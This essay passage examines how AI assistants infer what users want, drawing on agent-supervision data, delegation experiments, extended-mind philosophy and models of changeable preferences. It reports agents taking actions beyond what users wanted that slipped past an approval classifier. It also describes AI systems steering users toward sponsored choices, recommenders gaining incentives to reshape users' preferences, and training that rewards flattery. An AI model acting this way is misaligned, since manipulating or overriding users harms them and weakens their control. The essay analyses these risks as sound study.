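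People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

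Experienced users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often than new users do, so an observer can't treat automatic approval as satisfaction and interruption as dissatisfaction. Anthropic's explanation is that new users review each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The same objection can therefore lead a new user to refuse an action and an experienced user to interrupt the agent. To compare the two, an observer needs to know how each person was supervising the agent, so the record of each person's capability state should include this.

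Other factors may also contribute. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted fewer requests from the start and taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program. Users changed their request in only 5% of cases. An agent that treated every interruption as a complaint about its results would often be wrong.

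The agent's own questions can be more useful for learning what users want. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). The agent then has the list of options the user was choosing from. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

As agents improve, they may get less of this evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An agent that learns from interventions therefore had fewer to learn from. Software is unusually easy to check, because people can run it and see if it works. The woman can't test a guided walk before Saturday, so she may take longer to learn when to step in.

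### Instructions that leave the awkward part out

The way an agent takes instructions can change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using tasks in which people could earn more by cheating. In one task, people reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, so they never had to tell it to lie.

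According to Disabled World, 95% of people who did the task themselves were honest, compared with 12–16% of those who set a goal for an AI agent. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, an observer who ignored the interface would conclude that the second group valued cheating, relative to honesty, almost 5 units more than the first, even though the groups differed only in how they did the task.

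*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the effect held whether delegation was voluntary or mandatory, which suggests that it did not arise simply because dishonest people were keener to delegate. People also requested more cheating when they steered the machine by choosing its training data, which again let them avoid stating what it should do.

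These people may always have wanted the extra money and disliked only the act of lying, or the vague goal may have let them avoid deciding whether to cheat. Either way, their choice depended partly on how it felt to give the instruction. An agent that explained the choice by the outcome alone might infer that its user doesn't mind lying for money. It might then lie on a form when she would have refused if it had asked her plainly. A human assistant might have refused to lie. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* notes that machines are often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

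### Good advice that leaves people worse off

An agent can also leave the actions to the person and only suggest what to do. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that suggesting the best action at every step can be worse than saying nothing, even though suggesting seems safer than acting.

The example can be pictured as a walk with two forks. At the first, the left path is worth 0.5 and the right path leads to the second fork. There, the left path is worth −1 and the right path is worth 1, so the best route is to go right twice. An inexperienced walker on her own goes left at the first fork and gets 0.5. If she reached the second fork, she would choose at random, for an average of 0.

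Now an assistant suggests "right" at both forks, and she follows each suggestion with probability α. Her expected reward is

(1 − α) / 2 + α².

The first term covers the times she ignores the first suggestion and takes the safe path, and the second covers the times she follows both suggestions. If she follows the first and ignores the second, she gets 0 on average. If α is 0.25, her expected reward is 0.44, less than the 0.5 she would get without help. The advice improves on her own choices only if she follows it more than half the time. For someone who follows it less often, the assistant should suggest the safe path.

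To give good advice, the assistant therefore has to estimate how often she follows suggestions and what she does when she doesn't. Dieckow and Murena's method updates its estimates after every action, using

P(a) = α · [a is the suggestion] + (1 − α) · π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that she would choose action a on her own, and the square brackets are 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The formula also explains why following a suggestion is weak evidence of a preference. She may have done what she was going to do anyway, or she may have just taken the advice. If she does something else, the first term vanishes and the action reflects her own way of choosing.

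They tested the method on simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid and were attracted or repelled by landmarks. When users followed at most 30% of suggestions, the method did significantly better than always suggesting the best action, and about as well as an assistant that knew the user's habits in advance. Assistants did worst when they greatly overestimated how often users would follow their suggestions. When each suggestion made users less likely to follow the next, an assistant that could stay silent learned to save its advice for when it mattered most.

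The users were simulated, and their scores counted only the reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for each step. The landmarks therefore affected what the users did but not how well they scored. If someone avoids a viewpoint because they hate heights, this kind of assistant could predict the detour accurately and still treat it as an obstacle to work around.

### Work that people won't do alone

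An observer could try to avoid these problems by watching what people do without an agent. This has become hard, as METR found when it tried to measure whether AI makes experienced software developers faster. In a study that began in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part. Random assignment didn't fully solve the problem, because some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

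Suppose a developer has one task that takes 10 hours by hand and 8 with AI, and another that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would save her two-thirds of the total time. If she withholds the second task from a study of how much time AI saves, the study will find a saving of 20%.

METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, though both results are consistent with no effect. In the earlier study, AI had made tasks take 19% longer. METR thinks the true saving is now probably larger than its new figures suggest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a 20% speedup, compared with 6% overall, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect.

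An assistant that learned about people from their work without AI would have the same gap in its data. It would see them doing the jobs they don't mind doing by hand, and might conclude that they care little about the rest. The refusals are informative, since METR was paying $50 an hour and these developers passed up some of that money to keep using AI. But METR had paid $150 an hour in the earlier study, and it thinks the lower rate also put people off. The refusals also don't show whether developers wanted to save time or had come to dislike working by hand. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

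### Getting better evidence, and what it costs

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask about 8 times, few enough that its user might read each request. The estimate relies on Claude's judgment of each action. Nearly half of the actions were in software development, so an agent that shops and writes email would have to ask more often. Asking also keeps the user in control of what happens to them, which some researchers treat as a goal in its own right.

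Companies can reduce the number of requests further by having another AI decide which actions need approval, but that AI has to judge what the user has agreed to. Anthropic tested such a system for Claude Code. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the failures the company examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. The company hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

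Requests for permission prevent damage, but an agent won't learn much about a user's taste if she approves them without reading. To learn more, the agent could pick a few of its decisions at random and ask her to review them carefully alongside the alternatives. The choice has to be random because she would probably pick decisions that had already annoyed her. If she liked 13 of 20 decisions, the agent could estimate that she likes 65% of its choices, give or take about 21 percentage points. With 100 reviews, the margin would be about 9 points, but at two minutes each they would take her more than three hours.

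The agent could also estimate how often she checks by occasionally proposing something plainly wrong and cancelling it if she approves, much as a company might plant errors to test its raters. But raters are paid to catch mistakes, and a customer who discovers that her agent proposed the wrong boots on purpose may stop using it.

The last option is for her to make some choices without the agent. METR's experience suggests that people will resist this most where the agent saves them the most work. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't leave any out. A personal agent could ask less of her by finding the forty walks as usual but letting her choose one before it reveals its own pick. That would take her a few minutes, and the agent would have a record of what it had shown her.

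If someone choosing a walk also did the search herself, she might look at only three of the forty available. The agent would not have influenced her choice, but it would have to interpret that choice as one among three, because she might have preferred one of the thirty-seven she didn't see.

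## Whether the tool is part of the person

Letting the woman choose a walk before the agent reveals its pick assumes that her judgement is separate from the agent's. Some philosophers would question this. If she has relied on an assistant for years to remember, compare and plan, it may have become part of her mind, and asking what she wants without it would be like asking her when she is half asleep. The exoskeleton hardly raises the issue, because it moves her legs but doesn't help her think.

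### Otto and his notebook

The best-known argument for this view is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Choosing and pressing a button to turn it on screen takes about 300, and players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, it would seem natural to call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the head. Under their parity principle, if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

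They then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does the same job for him as memory does for her. If we said instead that he only believed the notebook contained the address, we would have to mention the notebook every time we explained something he did, whereas nobody explains Inga's trip by her beliefs about her memory.

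A notebook qualifies only if its owner uses it much as Otto uses his. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant (constant availability), and he can easily find what he needs (easy access). He believes what he reads without checking it (automatic endorsement), and he consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there (past endorsement). Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that past endorsement is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also leave open whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else had slipped into the notebook. Clark believed the central thesis more strongly than Chalmers did, and they listed their names in that order.

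### Objections to the extended mind

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They complain that Clark ignores what goes on inside the object. A pencil doesn't think just because it is connected to something that does, and neither does a notebook, which contains only ink.

A defender can answer that the pencil doesn't have to think. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but neurons are parts of something that does. The question is then what makes something a part. Adams and Maher (a different Adams), in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the case for extended minds rests on a fallacy, but they require that the person and the tool together produce something with meaning, and that the whole take responsibility for it.

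Another objection is that this view extends the mind too far. If Otto's notebook contains his beliefs, someone who looks everything up on her phone might count as believing every article in an online encyclopedia, including those she has never read. Clark and Chalmers reply that the internet would fail several of their conditions for most people. The condition that most clearly excludes unread articles is that the person must have consciously endorsed the information in the past, but they doubt that this condition is necessary. Without it, someone who trusts her phone completely comes close to counting as believing the unread articles.

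The philosopher Robert Rupert defends a more modest view in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). On this embedded view, as Wilson (2013) describes it, things outside the head can deeply influence thinking, but the thinking itself takes place inside. The embedded explanation is that Otto wanted to see the exhibition, knew that his notebook had the address, and looked it up. This has one more step than Clark and Chalmers's explanation, but it avoids putting memories and notebook entries in the same category when they work so differently. Memories, unlike notebook entries, fade and get mixed up with each other. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the matter, since both views predict that Otto will walk to 53rd Street.

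### Whose wants the assistant is inferring

These philosophers wrote mostly about memory and belief, and hardly any of them discuss preference inference, so applying their views to it requires extrapolation. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders*, write A[E] for a person A whose mind a tool E extends, and A + E for a person working alongside a separate system. In A[E] there is only one set of wants to infer. The woman's choices with the tool are then as much her own as those she makes from memory, and her choices without it show how she behaves with part of her mind missing. If the embedded view is right, her unaided judgement keeps a special standing, and an observer has to work out how much the tool influences it from outside.

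Suppose she picks a quiet walk over a busy one 90% of the time with her assistant and 60% without it. Both views include the assistant in her capability state and predict the same behaviour next Saturday, but they differ over how much she likes quiet. With β at 1, the 90% figure implies that a quiet walk is worth 2.2 more to her than a busy one, and the 60% figure implies 0.4 more. If the assistant only told her which walks were quiet, even someone who holds the embedded view could prefer the estimate of 2.2, because she knew more about what she was choosing. The dispute matters when the assistant did more than inform her, for instance by reminding her each time that she is the kind of person who likes quiet.

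Hernández-Orallo and Vold would count only some AI tools as extensions of their users. If someone sends a whole novel to a translation program, she has outsourced the job. If she works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes, the program may extend her. By this standard, an agent that on its own finds and books a walk is not part of the woman, while an assistant that helps her compare walks might be.

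Some agents may make the person part of the tool. Clark holds that extended thinking is still centred on a living organism. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this view, then challenges it by describing machines whose thinking extends into people. An agent that does all the planning and asks the woman only whether she approves uses her somewhat as Otto uses his notebook. If she became part of the agent, it would be a mistake to treat the combined system's goals as hers.

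Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, come closest to applying the extended mind to AI alignment. They argue that designers should align the human and the AI as a single system instead of trying to control the AI from outside. But they leave goals and value judgements to the human, so even on their view, an assistant that needs to know what the system is for should ask the human.

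Comparing her choices with and without the tool also raises a moral problem. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system someone reasons with needs justification even if the system is only scaffolding and not part of the person. A researcher who wants to switch off the woman's assistant for a month should therefore get her agreement, whether or not the assistant is part of her.

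### When a stored profile counts as a preference

Otto's notebook contains facts, while an assistant's memory of its user also contains her tastes. Clark and Chalmers touch on this only briefly, suggesting that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might store her beliefs about the meals she likes best, and that we might even call this an extended desire.

Suppose the assistant has watched the woman's choices and stored the line "prefers quiet walks". It uses the line whenever she plans a Saturday, she can call it up in a second, and she accepts what it suggests. If constant availability, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough, the line is her own standing preference, just as the address is Otto's own belief. The assistant would then be learning what she wants by reading its own notes, and it couldn't be wrong, because storing the line helped make it true.

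The assistant can solve the ordinary version of this problem by keeping track of what it proposed. Suppose it is 70% sure that she prefers quiet walks when it writes the line, and from then on it proposes only quiet ones. She accepts nine proposals in ten without thinking. The rest of the time she chooses for herself by the Boltzmann formula, with the kind she likes worth 1 more than the other. After ten quiet walks in a row, the assistant should be 79% sure. If it treats all ten as free choices, it will mistakenly become more than 99.9% sure. But if the line is her preference, the assistant is right to be nearly certain.

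False beliefs are also usually easier to discover than mistakes about one's own tastes. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto's whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. When he gets there, he will find no museum. If "prefers quiet walks" is wrong, the woman will still have a pleasant enough walk, and nothing about it will show her that she would have enjoyed company more.

Requiring automatic endorsement doesn't break the circle, because the less the woman checks the profile's suggestions, the better the profile meets that condition. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people shouldn't automatically endorse what a language model tells them, so a model that someone uses well is something she consults, not an extension of her mind. By the same reasoning, the profile isn't part of the woman if she checks every suggestion, though her approval is then good evidence of what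 she likes. If she never checks, the profile may be part of her, but her approval is no evidence of what she likes.

Past endorsement is a better test. If the assistant inferred "prefers quiet walks" and the user never consciously accepted it, that line isn't hers. A rule she dictated does count as hers, because it is there as a result of her accepting it. OpenAI's dots, which learn from their users and also let them set rules, could contain both kinds of line.

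This defence depends on conscious endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of, and an assistant could meet it too easily. It might display "You seem to prefer quiet walks. Is that right?" and wait for a tap. If she taps without thinking, she hasn't consciously endorsed anything, although the record will look as if she had. Even if she thinks about it, she is judging a description the assistant wrote, and on her own she might have described her taste in terms of birdsong. Adams and Maher's requirement suggests a stricter test, which is whether she and the assistant together would notice that the description was wrong and correct it.

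Clark and Chalmers's own reasoning also supports keeping the profile separate. They leave the notebook out of their explanations because it is a constant in Otto's life, so mentioning it would be redundant. A profile that an assistant revises every night isn't constant. If she goes on busy walks in May and quiet ones in June, that may be because the assistant changed a line in between, and an observer who left the profile out would miss this.

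The profile may also be the assistant's notebook. *ChatGPT, extended* describes Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions by looking things up in Andy Clark's works, and examines whether such a system is extended. An assistant that looks up the woman's tastes in a stored profile works in a similar way. If the profile extended both the woman and the assistant, the same line would be both her preference and the assistant's belief about it, so comparing the two could never reveal a mistake.

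The safest course is to treat the profile as a tool in her capability state, k, and keep it out of her reward function, r. The assistant should also record whether she stated each line, confirmed it when asked, or never saw it. This doesn't require rejecting the extended mind altogether, since someone could accept that a notebook contains Otto's beliefs and still deny that a file written by a company's software contains the woman's tastes.

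### Tools that adapt and make suggestions

Unlike Otto's notebook, newer tools can write things by themselves, but Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) treats them as a continuation of what people have always done. He argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI.

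Hernández-Orallo and Vold see a bigger change, because AI extenders carry out cognitive processes of their own and learn from the person they extend. They define a cognitive extender as an external aid to a person's thinking that, when removed, takes away all of the benefit it gave her, or more. "Or more" allows for atrophy, in which she ends up worse at the task than before she had the tool. Atrophy weakens the comparison between her aided and unaided choices, because switching off an assistant after five years won't return her to how she was before she used it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that anyone certifying an extender pay most attention to what happens when it changes or stops working.

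The definition doesn't mention endorsement, so it avoids the objection that people shouldn't trust a language model automatically. But it doesn't help with the stored profile. To find out whether the woman loses a benefit without the profile, we would have to know which walks are better for her, and if we took that answer from the profile, our reasoning would be circular again.

An extender that adapts can also weaken the evidence it learned from. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine one that notices which word a person tends to say before making a compelling argument, then suggests that word to prompt more such arguments. Once it does, her saying the word is weaker evidence that she has thought of a compelling argument.

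Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that neither the extended mind nor ordinary social interaction adequately describes generative AI. A language model makes suggestions, which a notebook doesn't, but it isn't an independent agent like a colleague. They develop "midtention", a term Barandiaran and Almendros introduced in an earlier article for something between intention and extension. It covers cases in which a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, while she keeps some sense of being its author. In their example, someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker takes it because it is what he meant. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI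 systems to supply more and more such words.

On the standard account, a person acts intentionally when she already has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Preference inference similarly assumes that the reward function exists before the choice. With midtention, part of what she intends arrives while she is acting. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo list several reasons she might adopt a suggestion, including that it is close to what she would have said, that she is lazy, or that she fears her own version would be worse. A log of accepted suggestions would look the same in each case.

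They describe such systems along two dimensions. Depth is how finely the person's and the machine's contributions interlock, from whole emails to single words to movements and neural activity. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. An observer inferring preferences needs a finer record as depth increases, because a finished sentence doesn't show which words the system proposed. More width makes accepted suggestions less informative, because the better a system predicts someone, the harder it is to tell what she would have written anyway from what she merely accepted.

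Rejections are more informative, but the AI influences them too. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that a writer can become more original by always writing something different from what an AI suggests. Her text would then contain none of the AI's words, but she would have written something else without it.

### Tools that serve someone else

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also imagine a diner wearing AI glasses that can read the wine list. When she hesitates over her order, the glasses whisper the name of a white wine whose producer has paid for the recommendation. The glasses have information about her tastes and what she is eating, so she may well like the wine, but two others on the list would have suited her just as well.

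Suppose all three wines are worth the same to her. 70% of the time she orders the sponsored wine, which the glasses whisper to her, and otherwise she picks at random. She will then order the sponsored wine 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. An observer who knows the wine list but doesn't know about the whisper will conclude, with β = 1, that the sponsored wine is worth 2.1 more to her than either alternative. Asking whether she enjoyed it won't correct the mistake, because she did enjoy it and would have enjoyed the others just as much.

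An assistant can therefore fit someone closely and still serve its maker's interests. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo warn that a company could train a system on a person's whole history and also on its own commercial aims, and that the person couldn't tell unless the system was open and trustworthy auditors had examined it. An auditor could change which wine the company is paid to promote and keep everything else the same. If diners' orders shifted toward the newly promoted wine, their tastes would not explain the shift.

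Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, give a general account of tools like this. They call any external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task scaffolding. Scaffolding is benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests to benefit someone else who helped shape it. They say their subject is scaffolding, not the boundaries of minds, so their argument doesn't depend on who is right about Otto.

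The main example is the slot machine. On early mechanical machines, a player who watched the reels could estimate the odds fairly well. On modern ones, a random number generator decides the result and the reels only display it. The generator can choose among many more positions than a player sees, and most of them show up as blanks. Suppose each of three reels appears to have 10 positions, one of them a jackpot, while the generator uses 50, still with only one jackpot. The chance of three jackpots looks like 1 in 1,000 but is 1 in 125,000. An observer who assumed that players knew the odds would conclude that they loved risk, when the display had led them to underestimate the risk they were taking.

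A company that can accurately predict what a person will do won't necessarily use that ability to help her. Timms and Spurrett describe a casino system, planned in 2005, that used a player's history to predict the "pain point" at which she would stop playing, so that staff could arrive just before it with vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, and casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine.

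The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that hostile scaffolding will usually be rare. Someone might tamper with Otto's notebook, but altering an underground map to mislead one passenger would take a lot of effort and rarely work, because many people use many copies at unpredictable times. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls everything around its customers and tries to influence all of them. The same is true of many apps, which can also identify their users. A personal assistant would be even easier to use against someone, since it has one user and already has her profile.

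To call scaffolding hostile, we have to know what is in the person's interests. A system that inferred this from how long people played would classify the slot machine as benign. Timms and Spurrett avoid this by making their own judgements, for example that becoming addicted to gambling is in nobody's interests. An assistant that learns what its user wants only from her behaviour starts without any such judgement.

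## Whose preferences count when the help changes them

An assistant with no judgement of its own about what is good for the woman can only go by what she wants. If its help changes what she wants, her answer after the help will differ from her answer before it.

Suppose the assistant can correctly predict how she would score a year with the exoskeleton and a year without it, both now and once she is used to climbing:

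| | A year without it | A year with it |
|---|---|---|
| By her preferences now | 10 | 6 |
| By her preferences afterwards | 4 | 12 |

At the moment she is fond of the park and would find the mountain a chore. After a year of climbing, she would find the park dull. Her present preferences say that the assistant shouldn't offer her the exoskeleton, by 10 to 6. If the assistant scores each life by the preferences she would have while living it, it should make the offer, because 12 beats 10. If it acts only when her earlier and later selves agree, it shouldn't, because her earlier self objects. ("Self" here is shorthand for a person at a particular time, with the preferences she then has.)

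Asking her afterwards won't settle the matter, because she will approve of whatever the assistant did. She will be glad if she gets the exoskeleton, and she will go on preferring life without it if she never does.

People face such choices without AI too. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. Conservation suits her present values, and police work would frustrate her. But she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and that she would then suit police work very slightly better than she now suits conservation.

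### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of such cases. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. It also has a transition rule,

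T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the probability that the assistant's action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The assistant's actions can therefore change the person who judges them.

The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably tell them apart. In the model, any self can score any moment, including moments that self will never live through. This matters because someone may object now to a future in which an AI has manipulated her into contentment.

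Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The exoskeleton is such a case. To choose a course of action, a designer has to add a rule for which of these reward functions count.

### How an assistant comes to have a reason to change someone

One natural rule is to score each year by the preferences she has during that year and add up the results. Suppose she still has her old preferences in her first year with the exoskeleton and the new ones from then on. Over H years, the totals are

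with it: 6 + 12 × (H − 1)

without it: 10 × H.

Over two years, leaving her alone scores 20 and changing her scores 18. Changing her scores higher over four years, by 42 to 40. An assistant that plans far enough ahead therefore has a reason to change her, although nobody told it to. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change, an assistant with a long enough planning horizon will make the change.

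In their own, less benign example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores a recommendation of one at −100 and being left alone at 10, but the first recommendation turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at 100. If the system adds up the scores he gives at the time, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0 over two rounds, but converting him wins by 100 to 30 over three. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to following this rule, because they typically count clicks as they happen.

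Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because its plan doesn't account for users later losing trust in its recommendations. YouTube experimented with longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

A person and a machine can also drift together when neither has a bad aim, because a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out.

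### Eight rules for whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The verdicts below apply them to the exoskeleton, assuming that she would never have taken up climbing by herself:

| Rule | Whose preferences score each year | Offer it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that year | Yes, over more than three years | Rewards making her easier to please |
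| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | No | Holds her to old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | No | Can't help her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has that year, if the assistant leaves their development alone | No | May permit almost nothing |
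| Myopic reward | Those she has now, one step ahead | No | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer picks | Depends | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | All those she could have | No | Often permits only inaction |

Existing training methods resemble several of these rules. When raters judge a chatbot's finished answer, they rely on whatever beliefs and feelings the answer has given them. This is similar to final reward, so flattery or false confidence can raise the answer's rating.

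Initial reward seems safer, since the assistant gains nothing by making the woman easier to please. But suppose a friend lends her an exoskeleton and she comes to love climbing. An assistant still working from her first preferences scores each year on the mountain at 6, so it has a reason to steer her back to the park. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a population whose values change and finds that the more strongly AI systems hold to people's past preferences, the worse people do. Updating quickly may offset some of the harm, but an assistant that does so will also follow changes it caused itself.

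Serving someone's first preferences can even require changing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to start writing. He comes to hate the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

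Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits good influence, called ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). An assistant may follow a plan only if every self the person could become scores it at least as high as having the assistant do nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one where switching to another passing plan could not raise one self's score without lowering another's. If the woman's present self scored a year with the exoskeleton at 11 instead of 6, the assistant could offer it, since both selves would then prefer it.

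The rule gives a veto to every self she could become, including one that only manipulation could produce. It also favours whatever happens if the assistant does nothing. Suppose she already has the exoskeleton and the assistant is considering whether to talk her out of using it. Her two selves disagree as before, so this time, under the rule, she should keep it.

People disagree in a similar way about nudges, which steer people's choices without taking options away. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accept a nudge if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a nudge could manipulate people into approving of it, and asks that they approve both before and after. The exoskeleton would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's.

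No rule based on the scores alone is likely to be right in every case. To show this, Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge when she is tired but is glad of it when she is energised. They give her the same scores as Bob, so someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone can't get both answers from one formula. Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller description of the two situations might tell them apart, but the designer would have to know what to include.

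### Whether the two selves share a scale

Ranking 12 above 10 assumes that a given score is worth the same on her later scale as on her present one, which her choices can't show. If we subtract 4 from both of her later scores, they become 0 and 8, and the Boltzmann formula still predicts the same choices because it depends only on the difference between the scores. But a life with the exoskeleton now scores 8, which is less than 10. Halving her later scores to 2 and 6 while doubling β also leaves her choices unchanged, and again the exoskeleton scores less than 10.

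Stretching or shifting the later scale does not change the other two verdicts. Judging by her earlier preferences involves comparing only 10 with 6. The agreement rule compares scores only within each self, and her later self still prefers the exoskeleton after any such change.

To convert one scale into the other, we would need two things that matter equally to both selves, much as the freezing and boiling points of water connect Celsius and Fahrenheit. Perhaps a bout of flu and a dinner with her sister would do. If she scores them 0 and 5 now and 0 and 10 later, each later point is worth half a present one, so 12 becomes 6 and the assistant shouldn't make the offer. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, doubts that such reference points exist for comparing different people's utilities. They are more plausible within one life, since the exoskeleton leaves most of hers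 unchanged. But we would still have to assume that the flu and the dinner matter equally to her at both times, because her choices can't confirm it.

Asking her to report her scores directly creates a different problem. If she knows that the assistant will add them up, her present self can win by reporting −100 for the exoskeleton instead of 6. Her later self could exaggerate in response. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the exaggeration would never stop.

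### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew argues that someone in this position should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. According to Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, the collective decides using a weighted sum of the utilities its selves assign to each outcome, with weights that add up to one.

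If w is the weight of the woman's present self, the two lives score

without it: 10w + 4(1 − w)

with it: 6w + 12(1 − w).

The two scores are equal when w, the weight on her present self, is two-thirds, so the exoskeleton wins if w is lower than that. With equal weights, it wins by 9 to 7. This calculation includes her later self's score for the life without the exoskeleton, in which that self would never exist. If we count her later self's score only for the life with the exoskeleton, the life without it scores 10, and the exoskeleton wins only if w is below one-third.

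According to Burri, Pettigrew's theory of rationality sets almost no limits on the weights. But Pettigrew does argue that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, such as those who share more of its memories and values. Weighting selves this way makes the offer less likely, and the more the exoskeleton would change her, the less likely the offer becomes.

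Burri objects that the advice to favour one's present self depends too much on where a person happens to start. Pettigrew's Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he favours his present self, the money goes to charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. She should buy the portraits if she follows the same advice, although it seems at least as reasonable for her to side with her better future self. Pettigrew's framework could allow for this by giving morally better preferences more weight, but someone would have to say which preferences are morally better.

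### When she can't know what she is choosing

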